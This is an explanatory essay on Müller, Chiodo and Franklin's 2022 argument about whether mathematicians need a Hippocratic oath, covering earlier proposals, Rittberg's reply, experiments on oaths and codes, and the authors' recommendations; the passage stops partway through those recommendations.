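# A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians: The Argument of Müller, Chiodo and Franklin

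## The 2022 paper and the calls for an oath that it surveys

For more than two thousand years, doctors have sworn versions of the Hippocratic oath, a promise about the ethics of medicine. Since the 1950s a few statisticians, mathematicians and modellers have proposed something similar for their own work, which now affects insurance premiums, credit scores, prison sentences and military planning. In *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?*, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2022) collected these proposals and tested whether a doctor's oath could fit mathematical work. They concluded that an oath would not be enough without the training, codes and institutions that support it in medicine.

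Dennis Müller was then at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, Maurice Chiodo taught mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, and James Franklin worked at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. They completed a preprint in December 2021, and the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* published the final version on 30 August 2022. Part I of the paper is a history of ethical discussion among mathematicians. In Part II they go through a modern doctor's oath line by line, and in Part III they look for alternatives in the law and in the codes of neighbouring fields.

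The collaboration grew out of teaching at Cambridge. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) recalls that in October 2015, on the day of a careers fair, he spent the last nine minutes of a lecture asking students to think about who they would be giving their mathematical tools to. The students applauded, which had never happened to him mid-course. He gave his first full lecture on ethics in mathematics on 22 April 2016, and Müller, then a mature-age undergraduate at Cambridge, began contributing ideas in 2017. Franklin came to the subject separately, because his university's policy required an ethics course for mathematicians. His head of school told him that the department would be desperate to find a teacher if he didn't take it on.

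### Oaths, codes and professions

An oath is a solemn public promise to act in a certain general way. Breaking an ordinary promise, such as one to return a borrowed book, damages a person's reputation for reliability, but a doctor who swore to put patients first and then sells their records also puts their whole moral standing in question. Mathematicians who ask for a "Hippocratic oath" mean any oath to take the ethics of one's work seriously, not the ancient text.

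Müller and colleagues distinguish codes of ethics from codes of conduct. A code of ethics covers every ethical aspect of professional work, including its effect on the public. A code of conduct covers only how professionals behave personally, such as whether they are honest, competent and careful to credit the work of others. Britain's Royal Statistical Society calls its document a code of conduct, but it is broad enough to count as a code of ethics because it places the public good above the wishes of employers. The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications have only codes of conduct. A mathematician could follow every rule in a code of conduct while working on a product that harms people.

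Medicine has an oath and codes, and it is also a profession, with a defined membership, compulsory training, and a body that can admit, discipline and expel members. Mathematics as a whole is not a profession, and Müller and colleagues do not expect it to become one in the foreseeable future because its uses are too varied. Graduates go on to work as software engineers, analysts or statisticians, and many stop calling themselves mathematicians. In the preprint *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021), Müller, Chiodo and Franklin gave a working definition of a practising mathematician as someone with mathematical training who currently uses it in everyday work. They dropped this definition from the journal version and argued instead that nobody needs to settle exactly who counts, because the ethical problems arise from the foreseeable effects of the work. That answer is reasonable if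 the aim is to give advice, but it is less helpful for an oath, which needs identifiable people to swear it.

Actuaries are the exception within mathematics because they have professional bodies that license practitioners, oversee their education and enforce ethical codes. Actuaries traditionally calculated life insurance rates from mortality records, so that insurers would have the money to pay claims when policyholders died. In the mid-nineteenth century, new firms could make extravagant promises, collect premiums for some years and then go broke. The UK Parliament responded with heavy regulation, which it left to the profession to carry out, and other countries followed. The Actuaries Institute now presents its members' ethical code as an advantage over the data scientists who compete with them for jobs.

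Statistics is partly professionalised. The Royal Statistical Society, which has held a royal charter since 1887, accredits statisticians in the UK and introduced its first code in 1993, but accreditation is voluntary. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin described statistics as the next professionalised area of mathematics in their preprint, then softened this to "semi-professionalised" in the journal version. Actuaries and statisticians both show that mathematical work can be professionalised. Actuaries had one recognisable task, and a legislature was willing to act when it went wrong.

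### Pure and applied mathematics

Many mathematicians regard their subject as neutral and infer that only people in applied fields need ethical rules. University departments sort mathematics by topic, treating number theory, algebra and topology as pure, and statistics, optimisation and numerical analysis as applied. Müller and colleagues consider this the wrong division for ethical purposes, since cryptographers use number theory and a specialist in numerical analysis may study a method with no use in view. They instead classify mathematics by a person's aim. Someone trying to solve a problem outside mathematics is doing applied mathematics, and someone trying to find mathematical truth is doing pure mathematics, so the same expert may do both during a career.

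This removes a common exemption, since a number theorist who takes a job designing encryption can no longer claim that the field is pure. It also helps answer the objection that mathematics cannot have an ethics. Pythagoras' theorem is a proposition and cannot do wrong, but mathematics is also something people do. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin take this distinction from Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education.

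The division by purpose has a weakness, because research can have consequences unrelated to its purpose. Someone who found a fast way to factor large numbers, even out of pure curiosity, would break much of the encryption that protects online payments. Müller and colleagues allow for such cases only in general terms, saying that the consequences of pure research are occasionally large but usually remote and hard to predict. They largely agree with the American mathematician Reuben Hersh, who wrote in 1990 that the ethical component of pure research is "very small". Most people who have called for an oath were thinking of applied work.

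### The calls for an oath, 1952 to 2019

William Freeman wrote the earliest text in the survey, a set of principles for statisticians, for a 1952 special issue of *The American Statistician* on standards of conduct in business and government. By then statisticians worked on the census, drug trials and quality control in factories. The survey records no scandal behind the issue, but Freeman worried about the pressure on an honest worker "surrounded by the clamour of the marketplace or of the political arena". His principles have the statistician promise not to select figures to support a false conclusion. James Morton, writing in the same issue, was more explicit about the purpose of standards. He thought that theorists didn't need them and specialists in a particular subject seldom would, but that for the "fact finding statistician" they would serve "both as a morale builder and as a protective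 device". Statisticians can more easily refuse a request for convenient figures if they can cite a shared standard as well as their own scruples.

Not everyone in the field accepted the premise. In 1981 the statistician Anderson held that colleagues who violated accepted principles generally did so "out of ignorance or incompetence". If that is right, the remedy is better training rather than an oath.

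Chandler Davis, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the question to mathematicians in general in 1988, after two decades of argument about military work. In the mid-1960s he was one of 400 mathematicians who paid for advertisements in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* urging colleagues not to put mathematics in the service of the Vietnam War. The advertisements ran next to others for jobs in war work, according to Peace Magazine's *Chandler Davis retires from a career that has spanned science-fiction writing, mathematics* (1993). In 1988 the society's members passed, by a large majority, a referendum calling on mathematicians to have nothing to do with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s.

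Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* records that Davis modelled his proposal on the Buenos Aires Oath, which came out of a conference on scientists and disarmament. Those who take it pledge never to use their abilities merely for pay or prestige, or only because an employer or political leader tells them to. They also promise to consider the possible consequences of their research and to do it only if they personally believe it serves society and peace. This promise is far more demanding than Freeman's, which a statistician could keep in almost any job as long as the figures were honest. A mathematician who took an oath like Davis's would have to turn some jobs down. The profession also stood to lose money. In *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, Davis quoted a Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, who said of academic critics that he was "free not to give money". By early 1993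 Davis was helping the American Mathematical Society to write a code of ethics, though the society's present code is, in the terms of Müller and colleagues, a code of conduct.

Jean-Pierre Brans, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote an oath for a single field, operations research, whose practitioners build mathematical models to help organisations make decisions. He presented his Oath of Prometheus in the opening lecture of a European conference in Budapest in July 2000 and published his reasoning in Brans (2002). He argued that physicists model a world whose laws stay the same, whereas operations researchers model systems that a human decision-maker controls. In his view, man has taken the place of God in these systems, so he named the oath after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He thought that the field had first attended to rational calculation and then, from the 1970s, to the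 preferences of the decision-maker, and that it now had to take account of the people a decision affects, the environment and future generations. He wanted to start a discussion and obtain a commitment, and was not responding to a scandal. He wrote separate undertakings for the researcher, the teacher, the decision-maker and the consultant.

Brans hoped that operations researchers all over the world would take the oath, but only 75 had signed it by 2009. Müller and colleagues take this figure from Gass (2009), in *Ethical guidelines and codes in operations research*, and see it as some support for the view that an oath alone might not be sufficient. The field had little else in place that might have encouraged people to sign. Brans and Gallo reported in *Ethics in OR/MS* that the only national society of operations researchers with a code of ethics was the Japanese one, which adopted its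 code in March 2003.

The number of signatures, however, does not show whether the 75 signatories behaved differently afterwards. That would require comparing them with similar colleagues who did not sign, and even this could mislead, because the signatories were probably the people who cared most to begin with. The proposal also led to the EURO Working Group on Ethics and OR, which traces its foundation in 2001 to Brans's lecture and organised workshops and conference sessions for more than a decade. The OR Society, the national society in Britain, acknowledges the group's work in its *Statement of Ethical Principles*.

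The financial crisis of 2007–2008 led to the clearest case of an oath written in response to a disaster. Financial modellers had relied on a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate, among other things, how likely it was that many loans would fail together. Chiodo and Müller (2024), in *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics*, assign the formula a fundamental role in the crisis. In 2009 Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, specialists in financial mathematics, published a *Financial Modelers' Manifesto*, which includes a short oath. The modeller acknowledges that "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations", and promises to spell out a model's assumptions and oversights and to give its users no false comfort about its accuracy. Derman and Wilmott wanted modellers to be candid with the people who would rely on the results, and to have some awareness of how large the effects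 could be. They did not ask anyone to stop building such models, and their modeller even undertakes to use them "boldly".

Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes the harm that algorithms can do, argued in 2018 that data scientists ought to have an oath. A mortgage applicant's postcode, for example, may help a lender to predict repayment, but in the United States it can also stand in for skin colour, so a factor that most people would exclude can affect the decision unnoticed. Many data scientists come straight from a mathematics degree with very little further training, and an oath might at least alert them to such problems. But O'Neil called an oath alone "insufficient for the task that lies ahead", because data scientists are not corporations, and a company still decides what to build even if its employees have sworn to be careful. Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani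 (2023), in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, found that supporters as different as the magazine *Wired* and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw an oath for data science as a form of soft regulation, though they themselves judged it a severely limited one.

The latest call in the survey came from Hannah Fry, a British mathematician and broadcaster, in a 2019 interview with *The Guardian*. Fry was worried about young people who move from mathematics and computer science departments into technology companies without ever being asked to think about ethics. The newspaper's report, *Maths & tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*, described a pledge that would commit scientists to think deeply about possible applications of their work and to pursue only those that, at the least, do no harm to society. Fry's contrast with medicine was mainly about teaching. Medical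 students "learn about ethics from day one", she said, while in mathematics "it's a bolt-on at best". An oath at graduation would not change this unless the teaching before it also changed.

### Single subfields and scandals

Müller and colleagues find that mathematicians had mostly discussed "ethics in X", where X is an applied subfield that has run into ethical trouble. They list seven such subfields: actuarial science, mathematical physics, statistics, operations research, financial mathematics, cryptography (after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance) and, most recently, algorithms and big data. Very few authors had considered the ethics of mathematics as a whole. Chiodo adds that the calls for an oath usually followed large-scale harm.

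The six calls fit this description unevenly. Derman and Wilmott match it exactly, and O'Neil comes close. Freeman and Brans were not responding to a scandal, Davis was resisting a government policy rather than reacting to an accident, and both Davis and Fry addressed mathematicians in general. The pattern is clearer in how colleagues received the proposals. Statistical societies later adopted codes, and operations researchers at least formed a working group, but the wider mathematical community of the late 1980s showed little interest in Davis's question. Hersh, who took up the subject shortly afterwards, felt he had to assure readers that he was not going to tell them what to do. Müller and colleagues connect the scarcity of general proposals with the absence of a profession. Every version of the doctor's oath has assumed a group whose work has clear limits, and it is much harder to say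 what mathematicians have in common.

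## Whether a doctor's oath can be adapted to mathematics

The physician Louis Lasagna rewrote the Hippocratic oath in 1964, and about a third of US medical schools use his version. Müller and colleagues chose it for their test because it is more detailed than the Declaration of Geneva, the World Medical Association's more widely used text. They divided it into ten sections and considered what each would mean for a mathematician. Most of the lines had some mathematical meaning. The difficulties came mainly from things a doctor can take for granted, such as having a patient.

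### Lines that carry over

Doctors who take Lasagna's oath promise not to be ashamed to say "I know not" and to call in colleagues when a patient needs their skills. Mathematicians need a broader version of this promise because doctors usually consult other doctors, while someone modelling a problem outside mathematics often needs advice from people in a different field.

In early 2020, British modellers tried to predict how Covid-19 would spread in care homes. They assumed that the homes would be well shielded if only staff went in and out, and suggested that this "cocooning" would reduce deaths. But agency staff worked in more than one home and carried the virus between them. Chiodo quotes one of the modellers, Ian Hall of the University of Manchester, who later said that plenty of academics and policymakers could have told them how connected the homes were with the community, "if we'd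 asked them". When an interviewer asked why they had thought the homes were shielded, Hall said, "We never checked." Between 2 March and 12 June 2020, 66,112 care-home residents died in England and Wales, and officials attributed 19,394 of these deaths to Covid-19. It is unclear how many a better model would have prevented.

A promise to admit ignorance might not have helped here, because the modellers did not realise they were missing something. They would have needed to promise something more specific, such as checking their assumptions with people who work in care homes.

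The promise to respect patients' privacy also carries over, but it is harder to keep. A doctor can protect a secret by not repeating it, but a model still reflects its training data after a company has deleted the records. A company can also use patterns in one group's data to make guesses about people who never supplied any. The line about preferring prevention to cure is simpler. For Müller and colleagues, it means looking for problems before releasing a product, in contrast to Silicon Valley's habit of "moving fast and breaking things".

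Müller, Chiodo and Franklin also adapt several other lines. Lasagna's warning against overtreatment becomes advice to use the right amount of mathematics and not to over-model a problem. His reminder that warmth may matter more than the surgeon's knife becomes a reminder not to reduce people to numbers. Doctors also promise to share their knowledge, and mathematicians could do the same, except where publishing a result at once would endanger critical systems. Some lines can be adapted only because they are vague. "Above all, I must not play at God" could apply to any algorithm that affects millions of people, but it gives the algorithm's author little idea of what to do differently.

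### Objections to an oath

The first line of Lasagna's oath refers to a covenant, which new doctors make with their peers and with the national body that accredits them. Mathematicians have nobody equivalent to make one with, because mathematics as a whole is not a profession. A university could have students take an oath at graduation, but it could not stop those who later broke it from working as mathematicians.

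A doctor has one person to serve. For a mathematician at a search engine company, the "patient" might be the people who search, the companies that buy advertisements, the people who see them, or the employer and its investors. Müller and colleagues note that the same oath binds pathologists, who don't see patients, so personal contact cannot be essential. But a pathologist's sample comes from one person, and nobody disputes that this person's interests come first.

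Harm is also harder to define in mathematics than in medicine. Doctors usually take "do no harm", a principle associated with the ancient oath, to mean that a treatment's benefits should outweigh its risks, so they may perform surgery even though it injures the patient. Doctor and patient normally share the goal of treating the patient's disease. Mathematicians often improve something that already works, and people may not agree that the project benefits anyone besides the employer. Mathematicians may also discover the harm only after their work is released. Few people had thought about the role of mathematics in political advertising before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a data company used the personal details of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

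Mathematicians may never meet the people their work affects, which makes mistakes harder to notice. A patient can tell the doctor that a treatment isn't working, or refuse to continue. Müller and colleagues concede that engineers and computer scientists have the same problem and have written codes of ethics anyway. Distance is therefore a weak reason for mathematicians to do without rules, though it is a good reason not to model those rules on the doctor's relationship with a patient.

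Careful drafting might solve all of these problems, but it would be much harder to make up for the lack of training and discipline. The doctor's oath says little about how to act, and doctors can manage with it because their profession trains and disciplines them. Müller and colleagues call the oath "merely an easy-to-remember reminder" of this system. Most mathematics graduates have had almost no ethical training, so an oath would remind them of very little. They might well also hear from their teachers that they never swore one.

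### A credit-scoring model

Credit scoring, which Müller and colleagues mention in connection with privacy, also shows how these objections combine. Lenders have long used records of past loans and bankruptcies to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Some newer models also use shopping habits, location and social media. Chiodo describes the company Lenddo, which asked for applicants' Facebook usernames and passwords to analyse, among other things, who their friends were. According to consumer advocates, Lenddo denied credit to people with a Facebook friend who had repaid a Lenddo loan late.

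A mathematician who builds such a model works for the scoring company. Its customer, the lender, wants few defaults. The applicant wants a loan, but not one that will end in bankruptcy. The model also uses information about the applicant's friends, who have not applied for anything. Other borrowers may pay more interest if the lender misjudges the risks.

As an invented example, suppose the lender earns £100 when someone repays a £1,000 loan and loses the full £1,000 when someone defaults. It breaks even if one borrower in 11 defaults, or about 9%. Now 100 people apply, and the model correctly gives each a 10% risk of default. Lending to all of them would earn £9,000 from the 90 who repay and lose £10,000 on the ten who don't, so the lender turns everyone down. The model has worked perfectly if the lender is the patient, but if the applicants are the patients, 90 have missed a loan they would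 have repaid and ten have avoided a debt they could not afford.

Facebook data might help the company to tell the 90 from the ten, but only if it also examined their friends. A mathematician who had sworn both to respect privacy and to prevent harm might be unable to keep both promises. An oath could resolve this conflict by putting the applicant first, but the mathematician would then have promised to act against the employer's interests in such cases, with no professional body to offer support.

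### Rittberg's case for a voluntary oath

The philosopher Colin Rittberg replied to the paper in *Hippocratic Oaths for Mathematicians?*, published in *Philosophia* in 2022. He agreed with most of the objections but thought they counted against only one kind of oath. He first drew on Sulmasy's work on medical oaths and de Bruin's work on oaths for bankers to identify seven features that make an oath more than a promise.

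People swear an oath in public, at a ceremony. They make a general commitment to particular beneficiaries and state their own function in society. They swear by something greater than themselves and the audience, which may be a god or, in secular versions, their honour or conscience, and they face sanctions if they break the oath. Together these features change how one can judge their later actions. People may disagree about whether a mathematician should develop an algorithm that breaks current encryption, but developing one would plainly be wrong for someone who had sworn to protect online privacy.

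Rittberg then distinguishes individual from structural interventions to improve behaviour. If a police officer disbelieves witnesses because of their skin colour, an individual intervention would be to urge the officer to stop, and a structural one would be to change how the police work. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that an oath would fail as a structural intervention in mathematics. Mathematicians have no single function in society and no clear beneficiary, so an oath for all of them would risk becoming a call to "be good". Swearing it would not make anyone a mathematician, whereas swearing a doctor's oath can mark a student's entry into medicine. Young mathematicians would also soon stop taking the oath seriously if they saw senior colleagues ignore it.

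In his view, a voluntary oath avoids these problems. People take on the role of oath-taker by swearing it. They can choose a narrow subject, such as the conduct of academic research, which makes the beneficiaries easier to identify. The group can expel anyone who breaks the oath. Members would mix with others who had made the same commitment and see fewer violations, and well-known mathematicians who joined might inspire others to follow.

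This is a reasonable defence of a small association of committed people, but each of the three solutions has a drawback. The role of "oath-taker" does not specify what the person does for society. An oath about academic research would leave out the young employees of technology companies whom Fry had in mind. Expulsion matters only if somebody outside the group cares about membership, and the group would still need a fair way of deciding who had broken the oath. Brans collected few signatures, which suggests that such a group could remain small for years. Rittberg is more convincing when he argues that sanctions can never make everyone behave well, and that mathematicians also need examples of good behaviour.

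Rittberg also accuses Müller and colleagues of confusing oaths with codes. He thinks they reject the oath for lacking the kind of enforcement that belongs with a code. The charge fits the preprint better than the published paper. In the preprint, Müller and colleagues turned to Lasagna's text without discussing the difference between oaths and codes. In the journal version, they added a paragraph stressing that mathematicians had called for "oaths rather than calls for codes". Rittberg seems to have worked from the preprint, since he quotes a sentence about medicine's "complicated" system of support in which the journal version has "complex". Yet he is partly right about the published paper too, because its introduction still describes the Hippocratic oath as the best-known of professional codes. The confusion does little damage to the argument, since Rittberg's own list of features includes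 sanctions, and mathematicians would lack ethical training whichever kind of document they adopted.

### Evidence on whether oaths change behaviour

Economists have tested oaths mostly by giving people a chance to lie for money. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and earn an amount that depends on the number they report. The researchers cannot tell who lied, but they can see whether a group reports too many profitable numbers. Tobias Beck and three colleagues used this method in *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?* (2020). Signing an honesty oath reduced lying more than working in pairs did, even when the experimenters paid one partner to monitor the other.

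A later experiment was less encouraging. Beck (2021), in *Dealing with Opportunism*, had advisers recommend an investment to someone who did not know its true value, and the advisers could earn more by exaggerating. More advisers told the truth under oath, but those who still lied told lies almost as large as before, took longer to decide and lied more strategically. The oath seems to have led people to choose between complete honesty and deliberate deception.

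Rittberg doubts that such experiments test real oaths. Participants sign a form without a ceremony, and their commitment ends with the experiment, whereas a doctor's oath is for life and puts the doctor's whole moral standing at risk. Researchers cannot solve the problem by studying doctors, because doctors who break their oath may also face legal penalties, and the two effects would be difficult to separate. He concludes that the effectiveness of a full oath is nearly impossible to test. This is a fair warning against applying the results directly to professional life, but it also weakens his own prediction that a voluntary oath would work better than a compulsory one. Beck and his colleagues could at least answer the objection about ceremony, because they had also signed a form without a ceremony when they entered the service of the German state of Hesse and swore not to take bribes.

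Larger trials have since confirmed that short promises can work, but not always. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Experts had proposed and selected the oaths, but they failed to predict which would work best. Anyone drafting an oath for mathematicians would therefore be unwise to assume they can easily tell which wording will work.

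Penalties seem to add to the effect of a pledge. *Honesty Pledges for the Behavioral Regulation of Dishonesty* describes a study of 1,158 people who solved problems for money. A control group reported solving 28% of them, while people who reported their own scores claimed 60%. That figure fell to 49% when people first made a pledge, and to 38% when they also faced a fine. If the control group's figure reflects what people really solved, the pledge alone removed about a third of the exaggeration, and the pledge and fine together about two-thirds. This supports the view that an oath works better when it is backed by discipline, though the pledge had some effect on its own.

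The Dutch banker's oath comes much closer to Rittberg's description. Since 2015 everyone who works in the financial sector in the Netherlands has had to swear it at a ceremony. They promise to balance the interests of everyone involved while making the customer's interests central, and can face disciplinary proceedings if they break the promise. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported research in which two-thirds of the staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

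Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether reminding bankers of their oath changed the advice they gave. They sent 51 professional auditors to 201 bank branches, posing as customers who had €12,000 in savings and wanted an €8,000 loan for a car. A Dutch institute for household finance recommended keeping €3,800 in reserve, which left enough to buy the car without borrowing. Still, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. When the customer first asked about the purpose of the banker's oath, only 29.9% did. Asking how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect.

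The advisers did not know that anyone was studying them, so this is better evidence about working life than a dice game. But all of them had already sworn the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. They may simply have treated a customer who knew about the oath as better informed. Weitzel and Kirchler cite earlier research in which customers who seemed financially sophisticated received better advice. Without a reminder, nearly half of the advisers still favoured a product that the customer did not need, about five years after the oath had become compulsory throughout the sector. Mathematicians would get fewer such reminders, because they rarely meet the people their models affect.

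Nearly all this research concerns honesty in situations where people know the right answer and have a reason to give a different one. It is most relevant to promises like Freeman's, which was not to select figures in support of a false conclusion. It is much less relevant to the care-home models, because the modellers were not lying.

### Chiodo's view in 2026

Chiodo returned to the question in his *Primer*, dated 7 October 2026, and called an oath "necessary, but not sufficient". He thinks doctors swear their oath "because they are ethical", so the oath is more an effect of an ethical culture than its cause. In his view, mathematicians should therefore begin with training and institutions. If that succeeds, in a generation or two the community may take it for granted that mathematics involves ethics, and an oath would then be "a natural final step".

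The order is sensible, but Chiodo does not show that the last step is necessary. According to Rittberg, German medical students swear no oath, so a profession can evidently manage without one. Chiodo also claims more about cause and effect than the evidence supports. In the 2022 paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that two thousand years of oaths had had a "deep and lasting impact" on medical culture, and the Dutch advisers behaved better after a mere mention of their oath. Oaths and professional culture probably influence each other. An oath that came only at the end of Chiodo's programme could remind mathematicians of what they had learned, but it would come too late to help the graduates Fry was worried about.

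## The code of ethics and other steps the authors recommend

Müller and colleagues looked for an alternative to the oath in the law and in the professional codes of fields such as engineering, computing and actuarial science. They found nearly the same general principles in both, and think mathematicians can learn from these principles whether or not they write a code of their own.

### The duty of care

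At one time, someone injured by a faulty product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wooden wheel on a Buick collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer. Buick knew that the dealer's customers would drive its cars without testing them again. Judge Cardozo therefore held that the company had a duty "to make it carefully", whatever its contracts said.

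British judges reached a similar conclusion in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). Mrs Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A café had sold the bottle, but she sued Stevenson, the manufacturer. Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can foresee are likely to injure their neighbours. By neighbours he meant people "so closely and directly affected" by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind.

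Müller and colleagues think this duty applies directly to mathematical products that could harm the public. They stress that failing to think about the effects of one's work is no excuse if those effects were reasonably foreseeable. On this view, the care-home modeller's explanation, "We never checked", would be no excuse if a careful modeller would have found out that agency staff moved between homes.

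Müller, Chiodo and Franklin put the principle too strongly when they write that anyone whose product can be foreseen to cause harm is liable for it. Atkin asked for reasonable care, so a firm that took proper precautions may not be liable even if somebody is hurt. Both cases also involved physical injury, and courts are generally more cautious about purely financial losses, such as those from a bad credit score. The injured person would normally sue the company rather than the employee who built the model. Müller and colleagues point out that every major business has lawyers who advise against causing foreseeable harm, which may give an employer a reason to listen when a mathematician raises a concern. For most individual mathematicians, the duty of care is probably more useful as a moral standard than as a legal threat.

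### Principles in other fields' codes

Several codes in quantitative fields refer to the public interest, which is a close equivalent of a "duty of care" and covers benefits as well as harms, though the codes do not use that phrase. The Royal Statistical Society, for example, puts the public good before employers' wishes. The Australian Computer Society tells members to identify the people their work might affect and to consider those people's interests explicitly. Engineers Australia adds the needs of future generations.

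Müller and colleagues class the codes of three mathematical societies as mere codes of conduct, but the difference is less sharp than this suggests. They themselves note that Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications has a rule similar to the Australian one. The ethical guidelines of the American Mathematical Society (2005) also require mathematicians whose work may affect public health, safety or welfare to disclose its implications to their employers and, if necessary, to the public. The society will consider helping whistle-blowers who suffer retaliation. Still, these provisions take up one short paragraph in a document that mostly concerns credit, refereeing and degrees.

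Müller and colleagues treat the remaining principles, which mostly concern personal conduct, as secondary. Honesty includes telling a client how likely the work is to reach a credible conclusion. The standard of competence is especially high for mathematicians because the public expects certainty from them, so they should prove whatever they can. British actuaries may not act at all while they have an unreconciled conflict of interest. Good communication involves asking the people an algorithm will affect what their interests are, not just guessing at them. It may also require disclosing the results of a suppressed trial if they point to a danger. For care with data, Müller and colleagues draw on the Oxford-Munich Code for data scientists, which requires them to keep an unaltered copy of their data and forbids them to re-identify people in data designed to conceal their identities.

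The last principle is protection against information asymmetry, which occurs when clients know too little to judge an expert's work. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in medicine in 1963. Patients cannot easily tell good treatment from bad, so a dishonest doctor could take advantage of them, and the whole profession needs a way to keep their trust. In Norman Bowie's summary, which Müller and colleagues quote, Arrow's solution was a code of ethics. By adopting a code, and perhaps paying to teach it, a profession shows that it values its reputation and will not exploit its clients' ignorance. Müller and colleagues think the argument applies even more strongly to mathematics, which is harder for outsiders to understand.

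But a client who cannot judge a mathematician's work will also struggle to tell whether the mathematician followed a code. Doctors' promises are easier to believe because doctors can lose their licences. Arrow's argument therefore supports a code backed by training and discipline much better than it supports a code alone. The argument is also about clients, and in credit scoring the client is the lender. The applicant, who knows least about the model, has no agreement with the mathematician and is protected only by the public-interest principle.

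### Whether a code would work better than an oath

Müller and colleagues admit that nobody could yet enforce a code for mathematicians. As with an oath, it would also be unclear who had to follow it. A code could also do harm by persuading the public that no new laws are needed. They quote Paula Boddington's warning about codes that end up only "calming public anxiety".

They argue that mathematicians with an ethical problem could consult a code instead of starting from scratch. Having no code might also suggest that mathematicians don't care about ethics, and there is some evidence that people think organisations with a code take ethics more seriously. A code could also be useful in court, where a mathematician could no longer claim that nobody had ever mentioned ethics. The Australian Computer Society advises its members that breaking its code could be grounds for a negligence claim, and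 that an expert witness may quote it.

The argument about appearances is the weakest, because a code may reassure people whether or not anyone follows it, which is what worries Boddington. The legal argument is better, since courts could give a code some force even without a professional body. Atkin's principle does not specify what reasonable care means for someone building a credit model, and a code could fill in the details. These would have to be specific, because a judge would learn nothing new from a rule such as "avoid harm".

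Several objections to an oath are less serious for a code. A code needs no covenant, and its authors can address it to anyone who does a certain kind of work. It can also list the groups a project affects and state whose interests come first. In the credit-scoring example, a mathematician following a rule like the Royal Statistical Society's would at least know that the lender's wishes are not final, but would not know how to weigh the applicants who would have repaid against those who would have ended up in debt.

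Remoteness is not a strong objection either, since engineers and computer scientists have codes of ethics. Some philosophers argue, however, that no one in particular is to blame for what large systems do, because too many people are involved. Müller and colleagues reply that people build these systems to produce certain results and often succeed. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, does what its designers intended.

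Weak enforcement counts as much against a code as against an oath. So does the lack of ethical training, though a code can at least explain what it requires. A code's main advantage is therefore its detail, which will help only if people use it.

### An experiment with software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical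 standards. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 dilemmas, or answered that they were unsure.

The code made no significant difference to the answers to any of the dilemmas. In one, developers could either copy data to a personal hard drive and finish their work at home or stay late at the office. Almost all the students would have stayed late, including 27 of the 29 who had seen the code and 32 of the 34 who had not, so the code had little room to improve their answers.

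The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. They also measured only what people said they would do. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and in several of them people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Müller and colleagues cite McNamara's experiment and accept that there is little evidence that reading a code improves behaviour in the short term.

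One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced the emissions of diesel cars only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have built such software, while those who did not mention it were significantly more willing. This result gives some support to teaching ethics through real cases, but it does not prove that knowing about the scandal changed the students' answers, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways. In a news release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said it was "admirable" that the ACM maintains its code, but asked what else the profession could do.

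### The four recommendations

Müller and colleagues conclude with four recommendations, which they order by how quickly and effectively people could carry them out, not by importance.

They first recommend that universities and companies that employ mathematicians write or revise their mission statements to cover the ethics of their mathematical work. This would be faster than getting mathematicians everywhere to agree, and it offers people who ask "Whose ethics?" an answer, namely the ethics of the people in the institution. Employers could also enforce the statements through their existing procedures. This partly meets O'Neil's objection that companies, rather than individual data scientists, decide what to build. But a company whose profits depend on a harmful product would be writing its own rules.

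Next, professional societies should call for a separate ethics course in every accredited mathematics degree and sponsor syllabuses with a common international core. They should also encourage lecturers to include ethics in ordinary mathematics courses. A lecture on compound interest, for instance, could discuss credit contracts that exploit people who know less about finance. This recommendation comes closest to what Fry wanted, and it would provide the training that an oath or code alone would not.

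The third recommendation is an international code of ethics that mathematical societies would develop together and adopt as official policy. It would put the public interest at its centre and distinguish between pure and applied work. Müller and colleagues expect agreement to take a long time, and hope that the mission statements will provide ideas for the code.

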